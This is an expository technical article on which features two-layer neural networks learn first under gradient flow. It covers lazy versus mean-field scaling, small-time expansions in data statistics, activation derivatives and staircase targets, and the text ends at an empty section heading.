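# Early feature learning in two-layer networks: what the first moments of gradient flow show about which features are learned first

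## Two-layer networks, gradient flow and what "learning a feature" means

A two-layer neural network makes its prediction by adding up the outputs of many simple units, called hidden neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, applies a fixed nonlinear function and multiplies the result by one further weight. Training adjusts all these weights to fit examples. In early feature learning, at the start of training, the hidden neurons' weights turn towards particular patterns in the input while the prediction has hardly improved. Because the network is still close to its starting point, mathematicians can write down approximate solutions of the training equations, which they mostly cannot do later on. These solutions show which patterns the network picks up first and how quickly. Two-layer networks are much smaller than the systems people use every day, but they are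 the smallest networks with hidden features to learn, and much of the exact theory concerns them.

### The network and its equations of motion

Write x for an input with d coordinates and y for its label, the number to predict. A network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x).

The hidden weight vector w_j has d entries, the output weight a_j is a single number, and σ is the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The square loss is L = ½ E[(y − f(x))²], where E is the average over the data. The residual r(x) = y − f(x) is the part of the label that the network does not yet predict.

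Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a differential equation in training time t. Differentiating the loss gives two equations for each neuron:

dw_j/dt = a_j E[ r(x) σ′(w_j·x) x ]

da_j/dt = E[ r(x) σ(w_j·x) ]

So the hidden vector moves along an average of the inputs, each weighted by its residual times the slope σ′ of the activation at that input. For a ReLU the slope is 1 or 0, so only the inputs that activate the neuron count. The output weight grows at a rate equal to the correlation between the neuron's activation and the residual. If the network carries a factor 1/m, both right-hand sides gain the same factor, and authors usually absorb it into the unit of time, as Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) do in *Learning time-scales in two-layers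 neural networks*.

The neurons affect one another only through the residual r. While f is close to zero, r is close to the label and nearly constant, so each neuron moves almost independently of the others. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of training on this fact. For ReLU networks, a_j² − ‖w_j‖² is also conserved throughout training, because zσ′(z) = σ(z) makes both squares grow at the same rate. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) uses this conservation to show that an output weight never changes sign if it starts at least as large in magnitude as its hidden vector.

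### What counts as a feature

A feature, in what follows, is a direction in input space, or a function of the input, that hidden neurons come to respond to through training. Take inputs with 100 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and let the label be simply the first coordinate, y = x_1. A neuron starts with a small random w, a short arrow pointing nowhere in particular; the cosine of its angle with the first axis is typically about 0.1 in size. While the arrow is short and the activation smooth, the slope σ′(w·x) is nearly the constant σ′(0), and the equation for w reduces to

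dw/dt ≈ a σ′(0) E[y x].

The vector E[y x] has a 1 in its first entry and zeros in the other 99, so only the first entry of the neuron's weight vector changes. The weight vector turns until it points along the first axis, or in the opposite direction if a σ′(0) is negative. The neuron's activation then depends almost entirely on x_1.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, sort other definitions of feature learning into three families. The first looks for change in the tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are under the linearised network. The second looks for change in the last hidden layer's representation, and the third treats features as directions in the space of hidden activations. They trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, the amount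 of change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. For a fully connected network on a synthetic task it did, but rescaling the output removed the difference while leaving the test error almost unchanged. Movement in the hidden layer is therefore evidence that the network has learned features, but only weak evidence that those features are useful. Even shuffled labels correlate with some pattern in a finite sample, and the equations above push neurons towards it.

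### Why the scale of the weights decides whether features are learned

Gradient flow doesn't necessarily rotate a neuron's input weight vector far. Training ends when the residual reaches zero, and a wide network can get there with tiny changes to each neuron. Suppose the sum over the m neurons is multiplied by a factor α, and the weights start at order one. If every neuron shifts by an amount δ in a direction that reduces the residual, the output changes by about α·m·δ. With α = 1/√m, changing the output by order one takes a δ of only 1/√m, which is a thousandth for a million neurons. With α = 1/m, it takes a δ of order one at any width.

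Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the small-movement case "lazy training". Any smooth model follows its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, at the beginning of training. Training is lazy when the model follows it to the end. For two-layer networks, they bound a measure of the departure from linearity by a quantity of order 1/√m + 1/(mα). This quantity vanishes with growing width when α = 1/√m but not when α = 1/m, in agreement with the count above. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large constant also makes it lazy, provided the output starts near zero, so width as such is not the cause. Larger initial weights have the same effect on a ReLU network. One of their experiments, with two-dimensional inputs and labels generated by a network of three neurons, shows both outcomes. The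 hidden vectors moved to the directions of those three neurons when the initial weights were small, but shifted only slightly when they were large. Both networks reached nearly zero training loss.

A lazy network is effectively a linear model on features fixed by its random initialisation, which severely limits what it can learn in high dimension. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), it cannot learn a target that is a single non-polynomial neuron from any number of samples polynomial in d. Under the 1/m scaling, which takes the name mean-field from physics, each neuron instead moves like a particle in a field that depends on the positions of all the others. In the infinite-width limit, the distribution of neurons follows a fully nonlinear partial differential equation. Berthier and colleagues point out that standard initialisations in deep learning software give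 output weights of order 1/√m, while state-of-the-art implementations use generalisations of the mean-field choice.

Small initialisation goes further in the same direction. Boursier and Flammarion start both a_j and w_j at size λ/√m, with λ far below 1. Because both layers carry the factor 1/√m, their product is of order λ²/m, so λ = 1 gives the mean-field scaling rather than the lazy one. Kunin and colleagues use a single parameter for the initial scale, which is very large in the lazy regime, 1 in the mean-field regime and far below 1 for small initialisation. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) separates regimes in a similar way, by how the relative change of the hidden weights behaves as the width grows. That change tends to zero in the linear regime, stays of order one at the boundary, and diverges in what the paper calls the condensed regime,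 where active neurons concentrate on a few directions.

The effect appears in the trained function as well as in the weights. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, fitted a network of 200 neurons to five points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. They used the same random initial weights each time, scaled by a factor λ. The fitted function changed as λ fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and at λ = 0.1 and below it looked like straight segments joining the points.

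### Targets with few directions, and two ways to expand them

To judge whether a neuron has found the right direction, theorists need targets that depend on specific directions in the input. In a single-index model, the label is y = φ(u·x), where u is a unit vector hidden from the network and φ is a one-variable function called the link function. In a multi-index model, y = g(u_1·x, …, u_r·x), the label depends on the input through r directions, with r much smaller than d. In real data, the relevant directions may differ from one group of inputs to another. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 25 clusters of inputs, each with its own predictive direction. They scored each neuron by the cosine of the angle between its weights and the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and predictive direction. After training, 15.7% of active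 neurons scored at least 0.9 with ReLU activation and 77.7% did with the smoother GELU activation, compared with none when the weights were randomly reoriented.

Two expansions break such targets into parts that a network can pick up at different speeds. For inputs whose coordinates are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the Fourier-Walsh expansion writes any function as a sum of products of coordinates. The function that equals 1 when z_1 and z_2 are both +1, and 0 otherwise, is

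¼ (1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_2).

Different products are uncorrelated, so the coefficient of each is just its average product with the function.

For a standard Gaussian variable z, the Hermite polynomials play the same role. Normalised so that E[h_k(z)²] = 1, the first few are h_0 = 1, h_1 = z, h_2 = (z² − 1)/√2 and h_3 = (z³ − 3z)/√6. In this basis, z² = h_0 + √2 h_2, which has no linear term, and z³ = 3h_1 + √6 h_3, whose linear term is 3h_1. The information exponent of a link function is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 with a non-zero Hermite coefficient. It is 2 for z², 1 for z³ and 3 for h_3.

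Hermite polynomials suit this problem because of how they correlate across directions. For unit vectors u and w and Gaussian x, the average of h_k(u·x) h_k(w·x) is (u·w)^k, and polynomials of different degree do not correlate at all. The correlation between the label φ(u·x) and a neuron σ(w·x) is therefore

Σ_k φ_k σ_k (u·w)^k,

where φ_k and σ_k are the Hermite coefficients of the link function and the activation. A random w in d dimensions has an overlap u·w of about 1/√d, so each extra degree weakens the initial signal by a factor of √d. This is why high information exponents make for slow starts. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) gives the usual rule for one-pass gradient methods with the square loss: the time to begin to find u grows roughly as d to the power of the exponent minus one.

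### Two meanings of "early"

Papers on the early dynamics use "early" for two different limits. A small-time expansion is a power series in t for hidden weights that start at zero. In early alignment, the weights start at random values of small scale λ, and the period of interest lasts a time of order log(1/λ), which grows without bound as λ goes to zero.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) use the small-time expansion in *The merged-staircase property*. Their inputs are ±1 vectors, and their target depends on a few of the d coordinates. Each hidden weight starts at about 1/√d, so in the limit of large d the weights on the relevant coordinates start at zero, while the output weights are of order one. The lowest power of t in each weight then gives the order in which the coordinates are learned. For the target z_1 + z_1 z_2 and a generic smooth activation, the weight on z_1 grows like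 t and the weight on z_2 like t². *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) expands around small output weights instead. To first order in t, the signal reaching the hidden layer then consists of the labels and the initial features, plus terms about the size of the output weights.

Such a series gives exact rates and shows which statistics of the data determine them. It holds only while t is small, so it can't show where a direction finally settles. The limit behind the series also comes with a time restriction. Abbe and colleagues bound the error between this limit and a network of finite dimension, but their bound grows like the exponential of the seventh power of training time, so it covers times of order one but not times that increase with d.

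Early alignment depends on a scaling property of the ReLU equations. While the residual stays equal to the label, doubling a neuron's a and w doubles the rate at which each changes. The neuron's direction therefore follows the same path whatever λ is, and its length grows by the same factor over a given time. A length that grows like λe^{ct} takes time log(1/λ)/c to reach order one, so the direction has time to converge if λ is small enough. Boursier and Flammarion make this precise for finite data sets, with a phase of length ε log(1/λ)/D, where D is the largest force the data exert on a neuron and ε is a constant below one third. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, for small initialisation, the true direction departs from the idealised path over any fixed time by at most a constant times m times the square of the initial scale. Such results require the weights to be small, but t can be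 large.

This limit can identify the final directions of the first phase, which an expansion in a few powers of t cannot. But it stops applying once the first neurons are large enough to change the residual, and the guarantees need λ below a threshold that depends on the data. The wait is also not always logarithmic, since the formula of Kunin and colleagues gives a wait of order 1/λ for a network with the activation σ(z) = z².

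The two limits can disagree about the same target. Take y = z_1 z_2, hold a neuron's output weight a fixed, and keep the leading terms for small hidden weights u_1 and u_2 on the two coordinates:

du_1/dt = a σ″(0) u_2 and du_2/dt = a σ″(0) u_1.

If both weights start at exactly zero, they stay there and every term of the power series vanishes. Weights that start at a random size λ grow exponentially and reach order one after a time proportional to log(1/λ). The weights of a real network start at size 1/√d, so a theorem that a network fails to learn some target "early" may mean only that learning takes a time of order log d.

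Neither limit covers the end of training, when hidden neurons can still learn. In *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, Zhou and Ge (2024) studied labels generated by a small ReLU network whose neurons span a low-dimensional subspace. One gradient step was enough to bring the hidden vectors into that subspace. Finding the exact directions of the generating neurons required a final stage at low loss, with a weight penalty that shrank towards zero. By the end of that stage, every hidden neuron had either aligned with one of those directions or vanished.

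## The first terms of the expansion and the data statistics they contain

In a small-time expansion, the powers of t multiply averages over the data, and these averages determine which directions the hidden weights take first. The calculation is shortest in the setup Abbe and colleagues use for the first phase of training, where the output weights a_j stay fixed at random values with mean zero and the hidden weights start at zero. We write the network as a mean over its neurons, f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x), and absorb the 1/m in the gradient into the unit of time. Because the output weights average to zero, f is zero at the start even if σ(0) is not.

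Three averages over the data appear:

- g = E[y x], the correlation of the label with each coordinate.
- M = E[y x xᵀ], a matrix whose entry (i, j) is the correlation of the label with the product x_i x_j.
- Σ = E[x xᵀ], the second moments of the inputs. Without an index, Σ stands for this matrix and not for a sum.

The activation enters through its derivatives at zero, m_1 = σ′(0) and m_2 = σ″(0). These symbols are unrelated to the width m. The brackets ⟨·⟩ denote a mean over neurons, so ⟨a²⟩ is the mean squared output weight.

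### Deriving the first two orders

At t = 0 the equation of motion for one neuron is dw/dt = a m_1 g, which gives w = a m_1 g t to first order.

For the second order, put this result back into the two places where the weights affect their own rate of change. The slope becomes

σ′(w·x) ≈ m_1 + m_2 (w·x) = m_1 + a m_1 m_2 t (g·x),

and the network's output becomes

f(x) ≈ m_1 ⟨a w⟩·x = m_1² ⟨a²⟩ t (g·x).

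The rate of change is therefore

dw/dt ≈ a E[ (y − m_1² ⟨a²⟩ t g·x) (m_1 + a m_1 m_2 t g·x) x ].

Multiplying out, dropping the t² part and integrating gives

w(t) = a m_1 g t + (t²/2) [ a² m_1 m_2 M g − a m_1³ ⟨a²⟩ Σ g ] + terms of order t³.

The linear term moves every neuron along g or −g, depending on the sign of a. Among all unit vectors v, the one along g maximizes the correlation E[y (v·x)] with the label, so it gives the best single linear predictor when the inputs are white (uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance, Σ = I).

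The i-th entry of M g is E[y (g·x) x_i], where g is the direction already found. The coordinate x_i therefore gains weight at second order if its product with g·x correlates with the label, even if x_i alone does not. The coefficient of M g contains a², so neurons with positive and negative output weights move in the same direction along M g but in opposite directions along g.

Suppose the inputs are white and symmetric and the target is y = x_1 + x_1 x_2, so g points along the first axis and M g along the second. Half the neurons have a = 1 and half have a = −1, with m_1 = m_2 = 1. At t = 0.2 the weights on the two coordinates are about (0.18, 0.02) for the positive neurons and (−0.18, 0.02) for the negative ones. The output contains about 18% of the target's x_1 term. Its coefficient of x_1 x_2 is m_2 ⟨a w_1 w_2⟩, or about 0.0036, which is less than half a per cent of the coefficient in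 the target. The hidden weights have therefore turned towards x_2, but the prediction barely depends on it.

For a single-index target on Gaussian inputs, g and M g both lie along the hidden direction u, so the second-order term changes only the speed along u. The t³ term adds further statistics, including M² g and the third-order average E[y (g·x)² x], whose coefficient contains σ‴(0).

Quantities that are quadratic in the weights start one power of t later. The mean of w wᵀ over neurons begins as t² m_1² ⟨a²⟩ g gᵀ, which has rank one. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) uses the same fact for randomly initialised layers. The matrix of products of weight changes and its first time derivative both vanish at initialisation, so the second derivative dominates early on. The paper compares this matrix with one built from the network's gradients with respect to the layer's inputs. The leading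 derivatives of the two matrices depend on the labels in the same way, which helps explain why the matrices are strongly correlated early in training.

### The correction for what the network has already fitted

The Σ g term comes from the output f and is the only term at this order through which neurons affect one another. With white inputs, this term points along g and only slows growth in that direction, so only M g can add a new direction.

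A network with a linear activation, σ(z) = m_1 z, shows where the slowing leads. For white inputs the exact solution is

w(t) = a g (1 − e^{−st}) / (m_1 ⟨a²⟩), with s = m_1² ⟨a²⟩.

Expanding the exponential gives back the linear term and the correction, so the correction is the start of an exponential saturation. A truncated series is accurate only when st is small. At st = 0.2, the two-term series gives 18% for the fraction of the label's linear part that the network has fit, and the exact value is 18.1%. At st = 1 the series gives 50% and the exact value is 63%. At st = 2 the series gives zero and the exact value is 86%.

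When the inputs are correlated, the same term also changes the direction of the weight vector. Suppose y = x_1, and let x_2 have correlation 0.5 with x_1 but no effect of its own on the label. Then g = (1, 0.5), so the neuron at first puts half as much weight on x_2 as on x_1. But Σ g = (1.25, 1), so the correction reduces the weight on x_2 by a larger fraction. At t = 0.2, with a = m_1 = ⟨a²⟩ = 1, the weights are (0.175, 0.08) and the ratio has fallen from 0.5 to 0.46. In the linear network it eventually falls to zero. An early snapshot of the weights can therefore contain directions that appear because of correlations among the inputs and that later training removes.

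### When the label has no linear correlation

If g = 0, as for the target z_1 z_2 in the previous section, only weights with a random start can grow. Keeping only the terms linear in w gives, for each neuron,

dw/dt ≈ a m_2 M w.

The output also has a part linear in the weights, m_1 ⟨a w⟩·x, but it averages to nearly zero in a wide network because the starting weights are independent of a and w is as likely as −w. If we write w as a combination of the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M only scales, the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is multiplied by e^{a m_2 μ t}.

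If a m_2 = 1 and M has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, then by t = 6 the components of w along the corresponding eigenvectors have grown by factors of e⁶ ≈ 403 and e³ ≈ 20. If they started equal, w now points within 3 degrees of the leading eigenvector. The process resembles power iteration, which finds a matrix's top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix, because a gradient step of size η multiplies w by I + η a m_2 M.

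The sign of a m_2 determines whether a neuron turns towards the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue or the one with the smallest. For y = x_1 x_2, M has eigenvalue +1 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1). Neurons with a m_2 > 0 turn towards the line through (1, 1), and those with a m_2 < 0 turn towards the line through (1, −1). The network needs both groups, since x_1 x_2 = ¼(x_1 + x_2)² − ¼(x_1 − x_2)².

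Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, derive the same two-part equation, a constant drift along g plus a multiple of M w, for each layer of a deep network that trains one layer at a time. They rank the eigenvectors of M by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, because the random coefficient of M can have either sign. The top-ranked eigenvector is the unit vector v with the largest |E[y (v·x)²]|, the direction in which the squared projection of the input best tracks the label. They also centre the labels, because with white inputs a non-zero mean label adds a multiple of the identity to M, which adds the same growth rate in every direction.

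They then built an algorithm that computes these directions from the data instead of training the hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, it beat layerwise gradient descent when there was little data and training was short. This is decent evidence that g and M contain much of the signal available early in training, though the experiment doesn't test whether trained weights follow the predicted paths.

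When several directions share the same eigenvalue of M, M does not determine which of them a neuron learns. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) analyzes such a case with Gaussian inputs. Its target applies h_2 + h_L, for some L > 2, to each of P orthogonal directions, so M has the same eigenvalue along all of them. In the paper's heuristic gradient-flow analysis, the second-order terms first raise the ratio of a neuron's squared weight inside the P-dimensional subspace to that outside it, from about P/d to order one. The terms from h_L then pull the neuron towards whichever of the P directions it happened to have the largest weight on when that stage began.

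### When the output weights train too

Training both layers from small values makes growth exponential even when g is not zero. Suppose σ(0) = 0 and m_1 = 1. While the residual is close to the label, the leading equations are

dw/dt ≈ a g and da/dt ≈ w·g.

Let s be the component of w along g. Then a + s grows as e^{‖g‖t} and a − s decays as e^{−‖g‖t}, while the components of w perpendicular to g do not change. A neuron ends up along g with a positive output weight if a + s starts positive, and along −g with a negative output weight if a + s starts negative.

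*Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) solves this linear system and proves that a real network follows it if, as the width m grows, the product of the two layers' starting scales shrinks faster than 1/m and the scale of the hidden weights shrinks faster than 1/√m. Under these conditions, the fraction of the hidden weights' total length that lies along g tends to 1 within the early period. If the hidden weights start larger than the output weights, they align only once the output weights have caught up, and the period lasts at least a time proportional to log m. Consistent with this, the time of best alignment grew linearly in log m in the paper's experiments on tanh networks with 50,000 to 1.6 million neurons. If the output weights start larger, the hidden weights align before the output weights have changed much, which is close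 to the case of fixed output weights above.

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) also treats the early phase as power iteration. The matrix has size d + 1, acts on w and a together, and depends only on the data.

A third possibility is to start the output weights near zero and the hidden weights at random. Each output weight then grows at a rate equal to its neuron's correlation with the label, and the neuron's hidden weights can move only after its output weight has grown. In the expansion from *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, the leading signal to the hidden layer is t Y Yᵀ F, where Y is the labels and F is the initial features, so the hidden weights change like t² rather than t. Abedsoltan and colleagues start their ReLU network this way, so that each output weight immediately takes the sign of its neuron's correlation.

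### How large the neglected terms are

We can bound the truncation error in the earlier setting, where the output weights are fixed and the hidden weights start at zero. If the labels, the inputs, the activation and its derivatives are bounded, the weights move at a bounded speed, so ‖w‖ is at most a constant times t. Replacing the slope σ′(w·x) by its linear approximation, or the output by its linear part, then causes an error of order ‖w‖², and hence of order t².

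It remains to rule out that small errors feed on themselves, because the true weights appear on the right-hand side of their own equation. Grönwall's inequality does this. Let e be the largest error over all neurons. If e starts at zero and grows at a rate of at most K e + C t², then

e(t) ≤ (C/3) t³ e^{Kt}.

For small t, the remainder is therefore of order t³, one power higher than the last term kept. Abbe and colleagues use this kind of argument for their staircase targets, in which each product of coordinates adds one coordinate to the previous product. They show that, up to some fixed time, each weight differs from its leading term by at most a constant times the next power of t. The constants depend on the activation and the number of relevant coordinates, but not on the dimension d.

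The two-term series can hold only until its second-order terms become as large as the linear term. The correction reaches that size at around t = 2/(m_1² ⟨a²⟩ ‖Σ‖), when the network has fitted most of the linear part of the label. The M g term reaches it at around t = 2/(|a m_2| ‖M‖), after which the neuron's direction also depends on M² g, M³ g and so on.

For random weights of starting size λ with g = 0, the neglected terms are quadratic in w. If the fastest component grows at rate μ, the same inequality gives a relative error of about λe^{μt}, which is roughly the length of the weight vector at time t. The exponential formula therefore holds until a time near log(1/λ)/μ, when the weights are no longer small. It can fail sooner for slower components, so it is more reliable for the first direction learned than for the second. With λ = 0.001 and growth rates of 1 and 0.5, the quadratic terms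 can match the slower component from about t = 4.6, while the faster component reaches order one only at about t = 6.9.

The theorem of Dandi and colleagues covers only a training time proportional to the starting scale α of the layer. Over that time, the drift along g moves the weights by order α, the M w term contributes order α², and the rest is at most of order α³. This establishes the form of the equation but not exponential growth by a large factor, which takes a time of order log(1/α). Dandi and colleagues expect only a general preference for large eigenvalues to persist outside this regime.

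### Features that the activation hides

Every statistic in the expansion is multiplied by derivatives of the activation at zero. If one of these derivatives is zero, the statistic drops out of the expansion, however strong it is in the data.

| Activation | σ′(0) | σ″(0) | Statistics of the label in the leading terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh z | 1 | 0 | g only |
| SiLU, z/(1 + e^{−z}) | ½ | ½ | g and M |
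| z tanh z | 0 | 2 | M only, and only from a non-zero start |

A tanh network without bias terms cannot learn the x_1 x_2 part of y = x_1 + x_1 x_2, because tanh is odd and so the network's output is an odd function of the input. On symmetric inputs, a weight on x_2 that starts at zero stays at zero. Shifting the activation sideways restores a non-zero second derivative at zero. With z tanh z, the linear correlation disappears instead, and weights that start at zero never move. For a staircase over P coordinates, Abbe and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring the activation and its first P derivatives to all be non-zero at zero.

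Chen and colleagues define an activation's multiplicity p as the order of its first non-vanishing derivative, which is 1 for tanh and 2 for z tanh z. According to *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), experiments suggest that small initial weights gather along at most 2p directions, with one opposite pair for tanh and two for z tanh z. The leading equations explain both counts. With tanh, neurons align with g or −g. With z tanh z, neurons with positive output weights align with plus or minus the top eigenvector of M, and those with negative output weights align with plus or minus the bottom one.

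The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the expansion does not apply to it directly, though high dimension can partly fix this. In the limit that Abbe and colleagues study, the weights on the many irrelevant coordinates add Gaussian noise of some standard deviation s to each neuron's input, so the effective activation is the average of σ over that noise. For a ReLU, this average has first derivative ½ and second derivative 1/(s√(2π)) at zero, so both g and M would appear in the expansion. This argument is a heuristic for ReLU networks because the theorems assume a smooth activation.

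### Features defined by the first gradient

Earlier work used the initial gradient itself to define a feature. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) built inputs from a dictionary of patterns, each present or absent. The label depended only on how many of k relevant patterns were present, and each relevant pattern correlated with the label. In their proof, the network first learns rough versions of the relevant directions, then improves them, and finally learns a classifier on top of them.

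They also proved that linear models on features fixed in advance must be exponentially large in k to do comparably well on some of these problems. When they made all patterns independent fair coin flips, no polynomial algorithm that uses only noisy averages of the data could learn even weakly. The expansion illustrates this last result, because if the label is the parity of three or more independent fair bits, both g and M vanish once the inputs are centred, and the first two orders contain no signal.

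In 2023 the same authors generalised the idea. Shi, Wei and Liang, in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, define for a ReLU neuron with weights w and threshold b the vector

G(w, b) = E[ y x 1(w·x > b) ],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. This is the neuron's gradient without the derivative of the loss, which is nearly constant while the output is close to zero. They ensure a zero output at the start by initialising neurons in groups that cancel. A unit vector D counts as a gradient feature if, with probability at least p over the random start, G is long enough and lies in a narrow cone around D or −D.

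The main theorem compares the trained network with a benchmark, the best network of r neurons that uses only gradient features. With enough neurons, steps and samples, the trained network's error exceeds the benchmark error by at most a term that grows with r and the width of the cone, plus small errors from sampling and optimisation. The number of neurons needed grows roughly like r⁴/(pε⁴) for a target accuracy ε. The theorem makes few assumptions about the data and applies to mixtures of Gaussians, parities and multi-index models. Applying it to each problem requires showing that the benchmark error is small.

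For a smooth activation, the corresponding vector is E[y σ′(w·x) x] ≈ m_1 g + m_2 M w. If m_1 is not zero, all neurons have the same gradient feature, g, in the limit of small weights. ReLU neurons can have several gradient features because each neuron averages over a different part of the input space. For three Gaussian clusters, Shi and colleagues show that the initial gradients fall into three cones, one around each cluster's centre. The benchmark gives a final error but no order of learning or growth rates. It also depends on the gradient at initialisation, which for smooth neurons starting at zero contains g but not M g. M g enters the gradient only after the weights have begun to move along g.

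## Staircase targets: each feature makes the next one possible

In the second-order term of the expansion, a coordinate with no correlation of its own gained weight because the hidden weights had already moved along g. This mechanism can repeat. If the target contains the right products, weights on two coordinates can make a third gain weight, and weights on those three can do the same for a fourth. Abbe and colleagues (2022) worked out which targets allow this and, for the simplest of them, calculated how fast each coordinate gains weight.

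### The merged-staircase property

The inputs are d independent fair ±1 coordinates. The target depends on P of them, z_1 to z_P, whose positions are not given to the network, and P stays fixed while d grows. The target has the merged-staircase property if the products with non-zero coefficients in its Fourier-Walsh expansion can be ordered so that each contains at most one coordinate that no earlier product contains.

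The target z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3 has the property, but z_1 z_2 z_3 alone does not, because its only product adds three new coordinates at once. A product need not contain the one before it, so z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_2 z_3 + z_3 z_4 also qualifies. So does the sum of four single coordinates plus the product of all four, because that product adds no new coordinates. But z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_3 z_4 does not qualify, because z_3 z_4 adds two.

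The main result is that a two-layer network with mean-field scaling that sees each sample once can learn a target from a number of samples proportional to d only if the target has the property. The property is also sufficient, except for a set of coefficients with measure zero. Linear methods do not benefit from the property, and need on the order of d³ samples for both z_1 z_2 z_3 and the three-step staircase.

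### Taking the input dimension out of the equations

The proof first replaces training in d dimensions by a process in which d does not appear. Split each hidden vector into a part u on the P relevant coordinates and a part v on the others. As the last section noted, the irrelevant coordinates then act like Gaussian noise on the neuron's input, here with standard deviation s = ‖v‖. The initial distribution of v is the same if we flip the sign of any irrelevant coordinate, and training preserves this symmetry. The output of a very wide network therefore never depends on the irrelevant coordinates. Each neuron reduces to P + 2 numbers (a, u and s), and the network computes the mean over neurons of

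a E_G[ σ(u·z + sG) ], with G a standard Gaussian variable.

In the limit of large d, u starts at zero. For training times of order one, the gap between the full process and this limit shrinks like √((P + log d)/d), plus terms that vanish as the number of neurons grows and the steps shrink. Each step must be small compared with the batch size divided by d to average out the sampling noise, so training for time T uses about T·d samples. Abbe and colleagues conclude that a target is learnable with order d samples exactly when the limiting process, started at u = 0, can reach arbitrarily small error.

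### How fast each weight grows

Take the staircase α_1 z_1 + α_2 z_1 z_2 + … + α_P z_1⋯z_P with all coefficients non-zero, and let m_k be the k-th derivative of the activation at zero. In the first phase of training, the output weights keep fixed random values and the hidden weights start at exactly zero, so s is zero too. The weight on coordinate k follows

du_k/dt = a E[ (y − f) σ′(u·z) z_k ].

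Consider the k-th product in y. Multiplying it by z_k leaves z_1⋯z_{k−1}, since z_k² = 1. What remains is the average of z_1⋯z_{k−1} times σ′(u·z), which we can expand in powers of u·z. The first power with a non-zero average is (u·z)^{k−1}, because lower powers cannot contain all k − 1 coordinates. It contains the term u_1 z_1⋯u_{k−1} z_{k−1} in (k − 1)! different orders, which cancels the factorial in the Taylor series. To leading order, then,

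du_k/dt ≈ a α_k m_k u_1 u_2⋯u_{k−1}.

All other terms are smaller by at least one power of t. The shorter products in y give terms that contain u_k itself, the longer ones add a factor from a later weight, and the output f contributes only terms of order u_k or smaller.

If u_j grows like t to the power p_j, integrating this equation gives p_k = 1 + p_1 + … + p_{k−1}. The exponents are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or 2^(k−1) in general. With every α_k and m_k equal to 1,

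u_1 = at, u_2 = (at)²/2, u_3 = (at)⁴/8.

When at = 0.1, the three weights are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125, and a fourth would be below 10⁻¹⁰. Doubling the time doubles the first weight, multiplies the second by 4 and multiplies the third by 16. All the weights start to move at once, so "order of learning" here means the order of their sizes, not a sequence of separate events.

### Why such small weights are enough

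In the second phase, the hidden weights stay fixed and only the output weights change. The network is then a linear model whose features are the hidden neurons' activations, and it can fit the target if those activations are varied enough.

They are, because each neuron's hidden weights depend on its own fixed a. For three coordinates, the weights are proportional to a, a² and a⁴. The coefficient of a product in the neuron's activation is, to leading order, proportional to the product of the corresponding weights:

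| Product | 1 | z_1 | z_2 | z_1 z_2 | z_3 | z_1 z_3 | z_2 z_3 | z_1 z_2 z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Every product gets a different power of a, just as every whole number has its own binary expansion. Different powers of a are linearly independent on an interval, so no fixed combination of these coefficients is zero for all neurons. The second phase can therefore build any function of the three coordinates by reweighting the neurons, and the error falls exponentially to zero.

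The second phase can still be very slow, though. In the example with all constants equal to 1, the coefficient of z_1 z_2 z_3 is (at)⁷/16. If the first phase stops at t = 0.1 and a lies between −1 and 1, this coefficient is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Its mean square over the neurons is below 10⁻¹⁷, which limits the slowest rate in the second phase. The training time is finite and does not depend on d, as the theorem requires, but it is impractical. Abbe and colleagues estimate that their proof requires about d times a double exponential in P samples.

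The two-phase schedule also rests on several assumptions:

- The output weights are uniform on [−1, 1] and do not move while the hidden weights train. If they were all +1 or −1, there would be only two kinds of hidden neuron to combine.
- Training uses fresh samples throughout and no weight penalty.
- The activation is smooth and meets the condition on its derivatives at zero from the last section.

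For other merged-staircase targets, two coordinates can grow with the same power of a, so the leading powers are not enough. The general proof keeps more terms and shows that the determinant of a matrix is non-zero for almost all coefficients. It uses the activation (1 + z)^L near zero, with L = 2^(8P), which is almost 17 million for three coordinates. The result extends to almost every polynomial of that degree and, with a technical caveat, to generic smooth activations.

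### Training both layers at once

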